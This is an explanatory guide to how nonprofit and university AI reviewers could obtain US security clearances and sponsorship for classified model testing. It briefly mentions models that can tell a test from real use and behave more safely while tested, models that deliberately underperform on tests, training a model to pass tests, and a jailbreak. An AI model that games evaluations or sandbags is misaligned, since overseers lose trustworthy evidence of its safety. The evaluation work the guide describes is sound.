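# Security clearance sponsorship and facility clearances for nonprofit and university AI reviewers

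## When an AI reviewer needs a security clearance

A security clearance is a United States government decision that a person or organisation is eligible to see classified information, which the government protects because its release could damage national security. People cannot apply for one on their own, because a government body must first need them to have access. A private employer must usually also hold its own clearance, tied to classified work.

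Security clearances hardly mattered for most of the short history of AI safety testing, because the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, own them and can show them to whomever they choose. That partly changed in 2026, when President Trump ordered a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and the Commerce Department's testing office signed agreements that allow it to examine models in classified environments. Outsiders now cannot read some of the evidence about frontier models. They include reviewers, who examine evidence about a model's safety but do not work for its developer or belong to the government's permanent staff. Most reviewers work at universities or for evaluators, which are organisations, usually nonprofits, that test models or check developers' claims about them.

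### Classification levels and the conditions for access

The government classifies information at three levels, according to the damage that its release could be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the expected damage. Extra rules apply to some categories, including sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and the material for them. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for companies, universities and nonprofits that handle any of this information.

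A clearance on its own opens nothing. Under the regulation a person must meet three conditions before seeing a classified document:

- a favourable government decision on the person's eligibility, at the level of the document or higher;
- a signed nondisclosure agreement in a form the government has approved, which also limits what the person may later publish;
- a need-to-know, which is a judgement by someone who already holds the information that this person requires it for a task essential to a classified contract or programme.

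People outside government tend to overlook the need-to-know requirement. A university researcher who kept a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job would still have no right to read a classified AI test unless someone in charge of the test decided that the researcher needed to see it for work on a particular contract or programme.

"Access" also covers having the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, not just reading it. The regulation therefore applies to a reviewer who enters a secure site to run an unclassified experiment if nobody can reasonably prevent the reviewer from seeing classified screens or overhearing classified conversations.

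### Personnel clearances and facility clearances

A personnel clearance applies to a named individual, while a facility clearance, despite its name, applies to an organisation rather than its building. A favourable decision, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls an entity eligibility determination, does not authorise the organisation to store classified material on its premises. The government can grant broad eligibility or limit it to a particular contract, sponsoring agency or set of circumstances, an option that matters to a small evaluator planning one classified project.

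The requirements for facility and personnel clearances both apply once there is a classified contract. The term covers any contract, licence, agreement or grant whose performance requires access to classified information, even if the contract itself is entirely public. An evaluator still needs a facility clearance if it hires people who already hold personnel clearances.

A hypothetical US nonprofit has 30 staff, seven directors and a foreign donor who supplies 25% of its income. If a developer hires it to probe an unreleased model, the four reviewers who need access accept the developer's confidentiality terms and start work. If a government office wants the same four people to score the same model against a Secret test set, each of them needs a personnel clearance at Secret or above, and the nonprofit needs a matching facility clearance. The government also looks into the seven directors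 and the foreign donor.

Five "cognizant security agencies" run the system for private bodies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department also does this work for many other agencies under agreements with them. Within that department, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes most facility clearances. An evaluator cannot apply to DCSA itself. A contracting office, the part of an agency with authority to make purchases and awards, or an already cleared contractor has to make the request on its behalf.

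Some of the routes open to reviewers are at the margins of the programme. The regulation does not limit an agency's separate power to give access to an individual it designates itself. Homeland Security also runs a scheme for sharing classified information with operators of critical infrastructure, but the scheme's approvals are not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies do not have to accept them as one.

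### Which evidence about a model is classified

Whether an AI reviewer needs a clearance depends on whose information is under review, not on how dangerous or valuable it is. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, with an exception for nuclear matters. The weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be worth billions of dollars, and their theft might do more harm than the loss of many Secret documents, but they are ordinarily a trade secret rather than classified information.

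| Evidence | Who controls it | Does a reviewer need a clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an unreleased model, including versions without safeguards | Developer | No |
| Weights, internal activity, training records, the developer's own test results | Developer | No |
| Unclassified government information under legal handling rules | Agency | No, but the handling rules apply |
| Classified reports on how hostile states or criminals use AI | Agency | Yes |
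| Classified test questions and thresholds | Agency | Yes |
| A model's results on classified tests | Agency | Yes, unless the agency releases an unclassified version |
| Correct model output on nuclear weapon design | Government, possibly from the moment it exists | Possibly |

The last row is the awkward one because Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, regardless of who produced it. A reviewer who gets a working account of weapon design from a commercial model may therefore be holding classified information without ever handling a government document.

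Everything in the first two rows needs only the developer's consent and a contract, and evaluators are well practiced in handling it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do with little human help, sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can generate or read an unreleased model's output. They refer to the model by an animal codename (METR's example is "playful-panda"), even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practice deflecting awkward questions in mock sessions. METR also checks backgrounds and references when it hires, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

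METR's safeguards resemble those for classified material. Its background checks serve the same purpose as the eligibility decision, its confidentiality policy the same purpose as the nondisclosure agreement, and its siloing the same purpose as need-to-know. But METR and the developers agree on these measures between themselves, and METR's own account of them, from February 2026, includes no government clearance. The measures did contribute to a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls, but no agency could accept that certificate in place of a facility clearance.

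Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), asks for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Its reason is evaluation awareness, which means that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave more safely in the test. A clean result from outside testing is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The closest form of white-box access is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's own systems and under its security rules.

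Developers worry that giving outsiders this much access could expose sensitive information to competitors. In a separate piece, Apollo Research proposes that the third party review the sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. The public gets a more credible claim, and competitors learn nothing they can use. The reviewer doesn't need a clearance, because the developer owns all the information under review. The reviewer does need the developer's cooperation, and Apollo wants such reviews to become the norm rather than a one-off arrangement with a single willing company.

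For part of June 2026, a developer's consent was not enough to give a reviewer access to some AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written by five senators and published by the Office of Senator Schiff, recounts the episode. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the department did not fully lift the controls until 30 June. No one had classified the models. A foreign reviewer would have lost access even with a signed contract, and an American reviewer would also have lost it for part of that time.

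The episode also shows why reviewers might want to see the government's evidence. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. An independent reviewer could help judge whether that finding justified shutting down two leading models. The senators said only that the evidence was undisclosed, not that it was classified, but outsiders could not see it in either case.

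The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, suggests that third-party assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or the expertise. This is a weak endorsement of nonprofit evaluators, because the outsiders who already have classified data on, say, biological weapons are government laboratories and their contractors. An evaluator that specialises in detecting deception in models would bring different expertise, but would first have to get a clearance.

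### Executive Order 14409

The main reason an evaluator would want a clearance now is an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 assigns two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyberdefence.

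The first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches the threshold set in that process becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Commerce consults on the design of the process but has no named role in decisions about individual models.

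The second task was a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", who receive it before general release. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. Thirty days is far too short to obtain a clearance, so an outside reviewer who is to take part must hold one before the model arrives.

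The section does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because developers had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market. If that is right, the classified test and who can check it matter much more than the test's legal status suggests.

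One clause gives outsiders some hope by directing the agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". But the order doesn't define "researcher", and "as appropriate" leaves the choice with the agencies. A general provision at the end of the order also rules out any enforceable right for anyone. The assessment of a model need not include the test questions, and without them it is hard to check. The clause doesn't relax the rules on access either. An agency could share a classified assessment with a university researcher only if the researcher met all three conditions. Otherwise it would have to write an unclassified version, which is quicker and would serve many purposes, though the reader would have to trust the agency's summary.

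The order is also narrow because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It leaves out biological weapons, scheming and loss of human control, which are among the subjects on which nonprofit evaluators have done much of their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists further gaps: the order doesn't define a covered frontier model beyond the threshold that the agencies were to set, relies on existing appropriations, and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. The order doesn't prevent outside organisations from helping to build the benchmark, but it provides no pay or sponsorship for doing so.

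### Classified testing at the Commerce Department

The government was testing frontier models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the developers' main point of contact for such tests. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024 and reports that they have since been renegotiated.

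According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or absent safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. The agreements support testing in classified environments, but NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place in one, and the number could be small.

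The testers NIST mentions are evaluators from across government and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. NIST doesn't mention any nonprofit or university, but CAISI could in principle bring in outsiders for a classified evaluation. They would need clearances and a contract or other agreement with CAISI.

### The dispute over the unpublished framework

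In a letter of 3 August 2026, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly asked the administration whether independent, third-party experts can take part in the classified benchmarking process, in what capacity and under what legal authority. This was the fourth of nine requests for information, and the senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The question of legal authority matters because a contracting office needs an actual agreement before it can ask for anyone's clearance, so a vague assurance that officials welcome outside expertise would not help an evaluator much.

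By then the White House had finished the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites an official's statement that the work met its deadline, and cites reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly read a draft and sent joint comments. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

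There is a fair case for some of this secrecy, because publishing a set of hard cyberattack tests would help attackers measure and improve their own tools. Few of the critics dispute that. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold parts of the framework. They asked the president to publish its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Those parts would be the most useful to a reviewer because they would show whether there is a role for outsiders to apply for.

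Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, subject to listed exemptions. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government had handed over 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

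On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. It did so despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a model. "Cleared" appears to mean approved here, and nothing in the index indicates that the partners hold security clearances. The government draws the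 partners from the developers' confidential customer lists, so they are probably companies that use the models rather than organisations that check them.

The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the seven-page framework. The first protects classified national security information, so the government's position is that at least part of the framework is classified. The level is hard to tell because the government warns in its letter of "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the "serious damage" standard for Secret nor the "exceptionally grave damage" standard for Top Secret. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November 2026. If the claim stands, an evaluator will need a clearance to check whether the framework has any place for independent experts.

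## Finding a sponsor

An evaluator cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the NISPOM section on facility clearances, the request must come from a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance. Whichever makes the request is the evaluator's sponsor.

DCSA can clear a sponsored organisation only if it needs access to classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, and only if that access is consistent with national security. Independent checks on frontier models may serve the public, but they become a government requirement only when an agency decides to commission them.

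There is a sensible case for requiring a sponsor, since each cleared organisation is one more place from which secrets can leak, and the government pays for the investigations. Without the requirement, firms could also collect clearances to impress customers. Under the same section, contractors may not use their clearances in advertising. But the sponsorship rule works best when officials already know whom they want to hire, and badly for an outsider who wants to check something that no official has asked anyone to check.

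### What counts as a classified contract

The need for access normally comes from a classified contract. eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines classified contracts to include licences, agreements and grants as well as ordinary contracts, as long as the contractor cannot do the work without classified access.

The list of qualifying instruments is broad, and an evaluator does not have to sell the government anything. "Grant" includes cooperative agreements, in which the agency both funds the work and takes a substantial part in it. A cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can lend staff, equipment and services but cannot give its partner money, does not count as a grant, but it is still an agreement and should qualify if the work requires classified access. Under eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the companion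 regulation for agencies, even a memorandum of understanding is a type of agreement. The NISPOM definition also covers bids and negotiations that require classified access before anyone signs an agreement.

The performance condition is much stricter, because access has to be necessary for the work, not just useful. Reviewers who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would probably design better tests after reading intelligence reports on what real attackers lack. But if they can finish the job without the reports, the contract is not classified and they have no basis for a clearance.

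### Why an evaluator's usual funders cannot sponsor it

Nonprofit evaluators get most of their funding from donations by foundations and individuals, fees from developers, or both, and this funding does not come with a clearance sponsor.

A foundation cannot sponsor an evaluator for a clearance, because it is neither a contracting office nor a cleared contractor. Its grants do not qualify either, because the NISPOM uses "grant" only for federal awards. A foundation could pay for an evaluator's security staff, lawyers and secure computers, but that would not bring the evaluator closer to a clearance.

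A developer that holds a clearance usually can't sponsor the evaluators it hires. Under the NISPOM, a subcontract has to supply something needed to perform a prime contract, which is a contract that a government office has awarded for a government purpose. Developers usually hire evaluators for their own purposes instead, such as finding problems before release or keeping a public commitment to outside testing. An evaluator could therefore have tested models for every leading developer and still have no sponsor. An evaluator that refuses government money to protect its independence also gives up its most likely sponsor.

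### The sponsorship request

The process starts when an office that wants work done writes a statement of work, which sets out the tasks, and explains why they require classified information. The Department of Commerce's *Industrial Security Program*, for example, requires the justification to cover how and why the contractor needs "continuous access", at what level, for which task, and whether through meetings, documents or computer systems. Continuous access is hard to justify for reviewers who would come in for a few weeks to look at one model. Officials would probably find it easier to justify a standing group that examines each new model as it arrives.

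The contracting office then prepares a DD Form 254, whose full name is the Contract Security Classification Specification. Agencies must attach this form, or equivalent guidance, to every contract, agreement or solicitation that requires classified access. It covers:

- the classification level and any special categories of information;
- where the contractor will see or store the information, and limits on sending it elsewhere;
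- the classification guides that the contractor must follow;
- any permission to disclose information about the contract;
- the officials who interpret these instructions.

Two of these entries matter a great deal to an evaluator. One covers where its reviewers will see classified material. If they will see it only at a government site, the evaluator does not need separate approval to store it. The other covers disclosure. The contracting office must approve any public release of information about a classified contract, so an evaluator that usually publishes its findings would want to settle what it can publish before signing.

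Next, the sponsor submits the request to DCSA online. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020) explains each field of the form. The sponsor identifies the organisation, its proposed security officer, the contract and a government point of contact, and uploads a justification such as the DD Form 254. It must also explain, without disclosing anything classified, what the organisation's staff need to see. DCSA warns that its reviewers may not understand technical answers that leave out why the information has a given classification level. This is a real risk for AI reviews, because a phrase like "white-box probing for evaluation awareness" would mean little to most security officials. They could more easily check a plain explanation such as "reviewers must read the Secret test questions to judge whether the model failed them on purpose".

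Since 2020, Commerce has started routing its DD Forms 254 through a newer DCSA system called NI2. A contracting officer's representative drafts the form, a departmental security specialist reviews it, and the contracting officer, who cannot delegate the job, releases it to the contractor.

DCSA then checks that the need is real. It will probably call the government contact to discuss the contract, and it may reject the request if that person doesn't respond promptly. It can accept the request, reject it or ask for more information. Under its *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023), DCSA returns an incomplete request once, with a deadline for corrections. If the second submission has the same gap, DCSA rejects the request and the sponsor has to start again.

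When DCSA introduced that procedure, it put the rejection rate for sponsorship requests at 53%, with an average of 1.93 submissions per request, and aimed to reduce the rate to about 15%. The rate may have fallen since, but rejections were still a problem in March 2026. DCSA was then drafting a handbook meant to reduce rejections among newcomers, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, which oversees the programme.

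Mallow (2022), in *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance/FCL*, a briefing by a DCSA specialist, lists the top reasons for rejection:

- the contracting office has not authorised security requirements that go beyond the NISPOM;
- the DD Form 254 contains errors or gaps;
- the request shows no obvious need for classified access;
- the sponsor makes the request during a competition in which bidders don't need classified access;
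- the request conflicts with the DD Form 254.

A careful sponsor can fix missing authorisations, errors and contradictions. Having no need for access is a more serious problem for an evaluator, because redrafting won't help if the work can go ahead without classified information. Cost is not much of an obstacle at this stage because, according to Mallow, the government pays to process both facility and personnel clearances, and the organisation pays only for its own compliance with the NISPOM.

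### The circle of contracts and clearances

An uncleared organisation is an unattractive bidder for classified work because it cannot start straight away. If it loses the contract to a cleared rival, it has no need for access and so no basis for a clearance, which leaves it with the same disadvantage the next time it bids.

Federal rules let a sponsor request a facility clearance as early as the solicitation stage, when the agency invites bids, if the organisation must have classified access to take part. An agency can also award a contract to an uncleared organisation, which may then begin the unclassified parts while DCSA processes the clearance. If DCSA takes too long and the organisation misses out on the contract, the contracting office can ask DCSA to continue, so that the organisation qualifies for future classified work with any agency. But DCSA ends the clearance if no classified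 contract follows, so an evaluator that loses a competition can't keep its clearance in reserve until a suitable AI project comes along.

The relief at the solicitation stage is also limited. Most of what a bidder needs to know about a Secret job may be unclassified. If the bidder can take part without access to classified information, DCSA will reject an early request. If the bidder does need access, the sponsor must supply the contracting office's written approval and a DD Form 254 for the bidding stage.

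Agencies rarely provide that form before award, according to interviewees from companies of all sizes in the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), a defence contracting study by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Six interviewees suggested that contracting staff were unprepared to sponsor anyone or did not know how. The reasons they gave included a lack of time or training and a preference for leaving sponsorship to prime contractors. One described writing the form for the agency and still going through four to six rounds of corrections over weeks or months.

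Six people is a small sample, and companies that want more classified work have an interest in blaming the paperwork. Still, their account is consistent with DCSA's list of reasons for rejection, in which faulty forms are prominent. An AI evaluator should expect at least as much trouble as these companies had, because its contracting officer might be sponsoring an outsider for the first time and for an unfamiliar kind of work.

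MITRE recommended that agencies finish the form before inviting bids, and that they sponsor more small companies themselves. As of the March 2026 meeting, according to ISOO, the Defense Department planned to address these recommendations together with a forthcoming report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would soon offer companies a low-cost prototype contract in exchange for information about their products. DIU would then sponsor the companies and, if DCSA approved, hold their clearances for a period likely to exceed one year, so they could take part in classified discussions before winning a major contract. BRIDGES, a pilot at the Defense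 Department's research agency DARPA, addresses the same problem. However, DIU's plan is for start-ups and other small businesses with technology to sell, and a nonprofit that tests other people's models would struggle to fit that description.

### Whether Commerce can sponsor an evaluator

CAISI would be a natural sponsor because it already runs the government's tests of frontier models, and its agreements with developers allow classified testing. But its parent department, Commerce, is not one of the five cognizant security agencies, so it cannot decide for itself whether an organisation qualifies for a facility clearance.

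The Commerce Department can sponsor an organisation that has never held a clearance, even though Commerce is not one of the five cognizant security agencies. An agency outside the five must make an agreement with the Defense Department before it releases classified information to a private body, and Commerce has one. DCSA's *NISP Signatories* lists Commerce among 35 agencies for which the Defense Department provides industrial security services. DCSA decides who is eligible, approves any storage of classified material and inspects the contractors. Commerce writes the contract, decides what the contractor needs to see and supplies the classification guidance.

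CAISI's scientists probably couldn't send the request because they lack a contracting office's authority over acquisitions. Even with their support, an evaluator would need a contracting officer willing to do the paperwork.

The bigger obstacle is Commerce's own rule on awards. Federal regulations allow an agency to award the contract first and hold back the classified work until the clearance arrives. According to the Department of Commerce, however, its classified contracts may go only to companies with an active facility clearance. An uncleared evaluator would therefore have to get through the whole process before the award. It could start that early only if it needed classified information to bid. If Commerce advertised a classified testing job through an unclassified solicitation, the evaluator would have no way in, because DCSA would reject a request made before the award and Commerce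 would not make the award without a clearance. (Commerce also advises companies without a clearance that they may apply for one through DCSA's process. This is misleading, since only a sponsor can make the request.)

Commerce could get around this by putting part of the solicitation, such as a description of the test set, in a classified annex if bidders needed it to write a credible proposal. It would also have to approve access during the bidding. Commerce already requires a draft DD Form 254 with its solicitations for classified work, which is better than what MITRE's interviewees usually encountered.

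If DCSA allows such requests, a contracting office can also ask for a limited clearance, which covers only one narrowly defined contract and that office's own classified information. The office must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The evaluator must still meet the other requirements for a facility clearance. DCSA will confirm the clearance only to the office that requested it, and the clearance ends when the evaluator no longer needs access.

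Government agencies other than Commerce could also be sponsors. The June 2026 executive order assigned the classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, none of which is subject to Commerce's internal rule on awards. If one of them wants an outside evaluator to check the benchmark, its contracting office can use the more flexible federal rule, unless that agency has a similar restriction.

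### Whether a developer can sponsor an evaluator

A frontier developer could sponsor an evaluator if it held a facility clearance and needed the evaluator's help with a classified contract. The developer's clearance would have to be at least as high as the one the evaluator needs. For example, an agency might hire a developer to adapt a model for Secret work and require independent safety tests on Secret data. The developer could then subcontract the tests to an evaluator, write the DD Form 254 for the subcontract and send DCSA the sponsorship request.

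The developer might even be required to request a facility clearance for the evaluator. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a jobs site for people with clearances, cites a separate section of the NISPOM under which a prime contractor "will request" that the authorities start the process for a prospective subcontractor that lacks a clearance. That obligation applies only once the developer has chosen an uncleared evaluator for classified work, so the developer can avoid it by choosing someone else.

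An agreement with CAISI might not put a developer in a position to sponsor an evaluator. If the developer only hands over a model and government staff run the classified tests, the developer doesn't need classified access and has no classified work to share with an evaluator.

Some of MITRE's interviewees thought prime contractors were more efficient sponsors than agencies, because companies understand DCSA's process better and can coach a newcomer through it. Smaller companies were more wary, telling MITRE that prime contractors have reasons to prefer subcontractors that are already cleared, that subcontractors accept lower margins, and that the sponsor gains a great deal of power, sometimes including access to the smaller firm's proprietary information. In MITRE's questionnaire, 60% of responding academic institutions wanted the government to be their main or only sponsor, compared with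 30% of small and medium-sized businesses. The academic figure is only a rough guide because it comes from no more than 12 institutions.

An evaluator sponsored by the developer whose model it is judging would have a conflict of interest, because its clearance would depend on a subcontract the developer controls. After a harsh report, the developer could decline to renew the subcontract, and if the evaluator had no other classified work, DCSA could end its clearance. The developer might also learn how the evaluator's tests work, which would make it easier to train a model to pass them.

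Better terms could reduce the conflict. The subcontract could run for a fixed period whatever the evaluator finds, keep the evaluator's unreleased tests from the developer, and let the evaluator report directly to the government office paying for the work. The contracting office would have to insist on most of these terms, since a developer has little reason to offer them. Even then, reviewers would get only the classified information needed for that developer's contract. That access would not let them see the government's results for rival models or check whether the NSA had set its threshold for a covered frontier model correctly.

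### Three requests from one evaluator

The hypothetical nonprofit evaluator introduced earlier has 30 staff and four reviewers who need access, but no clearance. Its chances of finding a sponsor depend almost entirely on the kind of work it has found.

Suppose a developer hires a nonprofit to test an unreleased model for scheming. The developer has a facility clearance and offers to sponsor the nonprofit in case classified evidence about the model turns up later. DCSA should reject the request. The developer is the right kind of sponsor, but the testing is private work that requires no classified information, and DCSA doesn't grant clearances as a precaution.

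Suppose the nonprofit signs an agreement with CAISI to design unclassified tests for deception. The work serves a government purpose, and a Commerce contracting office could act as sponsor, but the request would still fail because the reviewers can do the whole job without classified access. The agreement would still help if CAISI later wanted them to score a model against a Secret test set. They would then need access, and the contracting office could add the task to the agreement and prepare a DD Form 254. However, Commerce might treat the change as a new classified award and require the nonprofit to already have an active clearance.

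The request most likely to succeed comes from a contractor that holds a Secret facility clearance and a Secret contract to test models for an agency. None of its staff can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, so it offers that part of the work to the nonprofit as a subcontract. The four reviewers would have to read the Secret questions alongside the model's answers. The contractor writes a DD Form 254 for the subcontract, explains the need in plain language and tells the agency's contact to expect a call from DCSA. If the forms are consistent, DCSA should accept the request. The reviewers still can't read the questions at that point, because DCSA has only agreed to consider the nonprofit and must now review its seven directors and foreign donor.

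## Getting the organisation cleared

When DCSA accepts a sponsorship request, it begins a separate review of the organisation. It looks at who runs the organisation, who could influence it and whether its staff can follow the security rules. DCSA does not consider the reviewers' skill, so an evaluator with an excellent technical record can still be held up because its bylaws contradict its list of managers.

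### The nine conditions

The facility clearance section of the NISPOM on eCFR sets nine conditions. An organisation must meet all of them to get a clearance and must go on meeting them to keep it:

- it has a legitimate government need for classified access, consistent with national security;
- it exists under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, a US territory or a recognised tribe;
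- it is located in the United States or its territories;
- it has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings;
- its three required officers hold personnel clearances, and the government has not barred them from its contracts;
- it is not under so much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that clearing it would be against the national interest;
- it has enough authorised and cleared employees to carry out the rules;
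- it poses no unacceptable risk to national security;
- it meets any other access requirements in law, regulation or DCSA's own policy.

Most US nonprofits would already meet the conditions on legal form, location and conduct. The conditions on foreign influence and national security risk are harder to predict, because they depend on DCSA's judgement and the regulation sets no threshold for either. The staffing conditions look easy to meet, but a small organisation may stop meeting them the day its only cleared security officer resigns.

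### The three required officers

Every cleared organisation needs a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat program senior official. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, all three must normally be US citizens, and each needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the facility clearance.

The senior management official answers for the whole organisation, so at a nonprofit this would usually be the executive director. The official must stay fully informed about the classified work, take classified threat reports into account when making decisions, and remain personally accountable for the site's operations. An executive director in this role cannot leave classified matters to a deputy.

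The facility security officer runs day-to-day security, and the insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might misuse their access. Both must be employees of the organisation, though an outside consultant can help them.

One person may hold more than one of the posts, depending on the size and complexity of the organisation's security operations. This is sensible for a small evaluator, since four cleared reviewers would not create enough work for two security officials, and each extra official means another background investigation. The text seems to allow one person to hold all three posts, though an executive director who also ran the insider threat programme would be responsible for monitoring herself. The organisation must always have a cleared employee as security officer, so it would do well to train one of its cleared reviewers as a deputy in case the officer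 leaves.

An organisation that processes classified information on its own computers needs a fourth official, an information system security manager. An evaluator whose reviewers work only at a government or contractor site can do without one. MITRE has recommended that every newly cleared organisation appoint one, which would include such evaluators.

### Which directors need clearances

The three officers go on a list of key management personnel. The list must also include anyone who holds a majority interest or stock in the organisation, and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence its management, operations or classified work. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so only the authority test applies. That test probably covers the whole board, because directors typically hire the chief executive, approve the budget and can change the organisation's policies.

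The test can also apply beyond the board. *Getting a Facility Clearance* gives the example of a silent investor with a veto. The nonprofit equivalent would be a founder or donor whose consent the bylaws require for major decisions.

The three officers on the list need clearances. For everyone else on it, DCSA either requires a clearance or allows the organisation to formally exclude the person from classified information. The board can propose exclusions, but DCSA decides.

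To exclude a director, the board must pass a resolution in wording that the regulation prescribes. The resolution gives the director's name and position and affirms three things:

- the director will not require, and will not have, access to any classified information disclosed to the organisation;
- the organisation can effectively and formally exclude the director from that information;
- the director does not hold a position that would allow him or her to adversely affect the organisation's policies or practices in performing classified contracts.

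The board then documents the action and sends DCSA a copy. Alternative wording excludes someone only from levels above their own clearance, as when a director has a Secret clearance and the organisation has a Top Secret one.

The statement about influence is the hard part for a nonprofit. A board can reasonably make it about an ordinary director who has one vote in seven and no role in running contracts, but it is much harder to make about a chair who supervises the executive director and sets the board's agenda. The regulation does not explicitly require a chair to have a clearance, but an evaluator should plan on it. The evaluator could strengthen the case for excluding the other directors by giving all decisions about classified work to a small committee of cleared directors.

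Excluding directors from classified information has a drawback for an organisation whose purpose is safety. If reviewers conclude from a classified test that a model is dangerous, they cannot tell the excluded directors what they found. Those directors can still oversee the budget, the staff time and the unclassified terms of the contract. But a board that wants the final say on every safety judgement would need more cleared members, and the facility clearance might then have to wait for each of their investigations.

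When a nonprofit belongs to a larger charity, DCSA processes the parent separately and either clears it, at the same level as the nonprofit or higher, or has the nonprofit exclude it. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) told parent companies to submit their governance documents, a list of key managers with their citizenship, ownership information, exclusion resolutions and a consolidated form on foreign interests. An evaluator that started as a project inside another charity might find it simpler to incorporate separately before looking for a sponsor.

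### The document package

The timetable starts with a welcome email from DCSA, which counts as Day 1. According to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), the organisation must submit its legal documents and forms through an online system by Day 20. For a nonprofit the package would include:

- its certificate of incorporation and bylaws;
- the list of key management personnel;
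- Standard Form 328, a signed questionnaire about foreign interests;
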